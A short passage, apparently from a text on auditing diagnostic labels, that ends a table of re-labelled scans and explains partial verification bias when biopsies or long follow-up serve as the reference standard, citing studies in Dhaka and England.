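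| Every re-label was right | 48 | 0 | 48 |

The label-change rate is 40% in both rows, so an auditor without biopsies could not tell whether the hospital should keep sending these scans to the expert.

Relying on biopsies alone can bring back partial verification bias, because a patient whose cancer both the radiologist and the classifier missed will seldom have a biopsy. The Dhaka study avoided this by giving everyone the laboratory test, and the English study by following women for 39 months. However, follow-up can count cancers that no expert could have found on the original scan, because a tumour that appears in the third year may not have been visible at the time.
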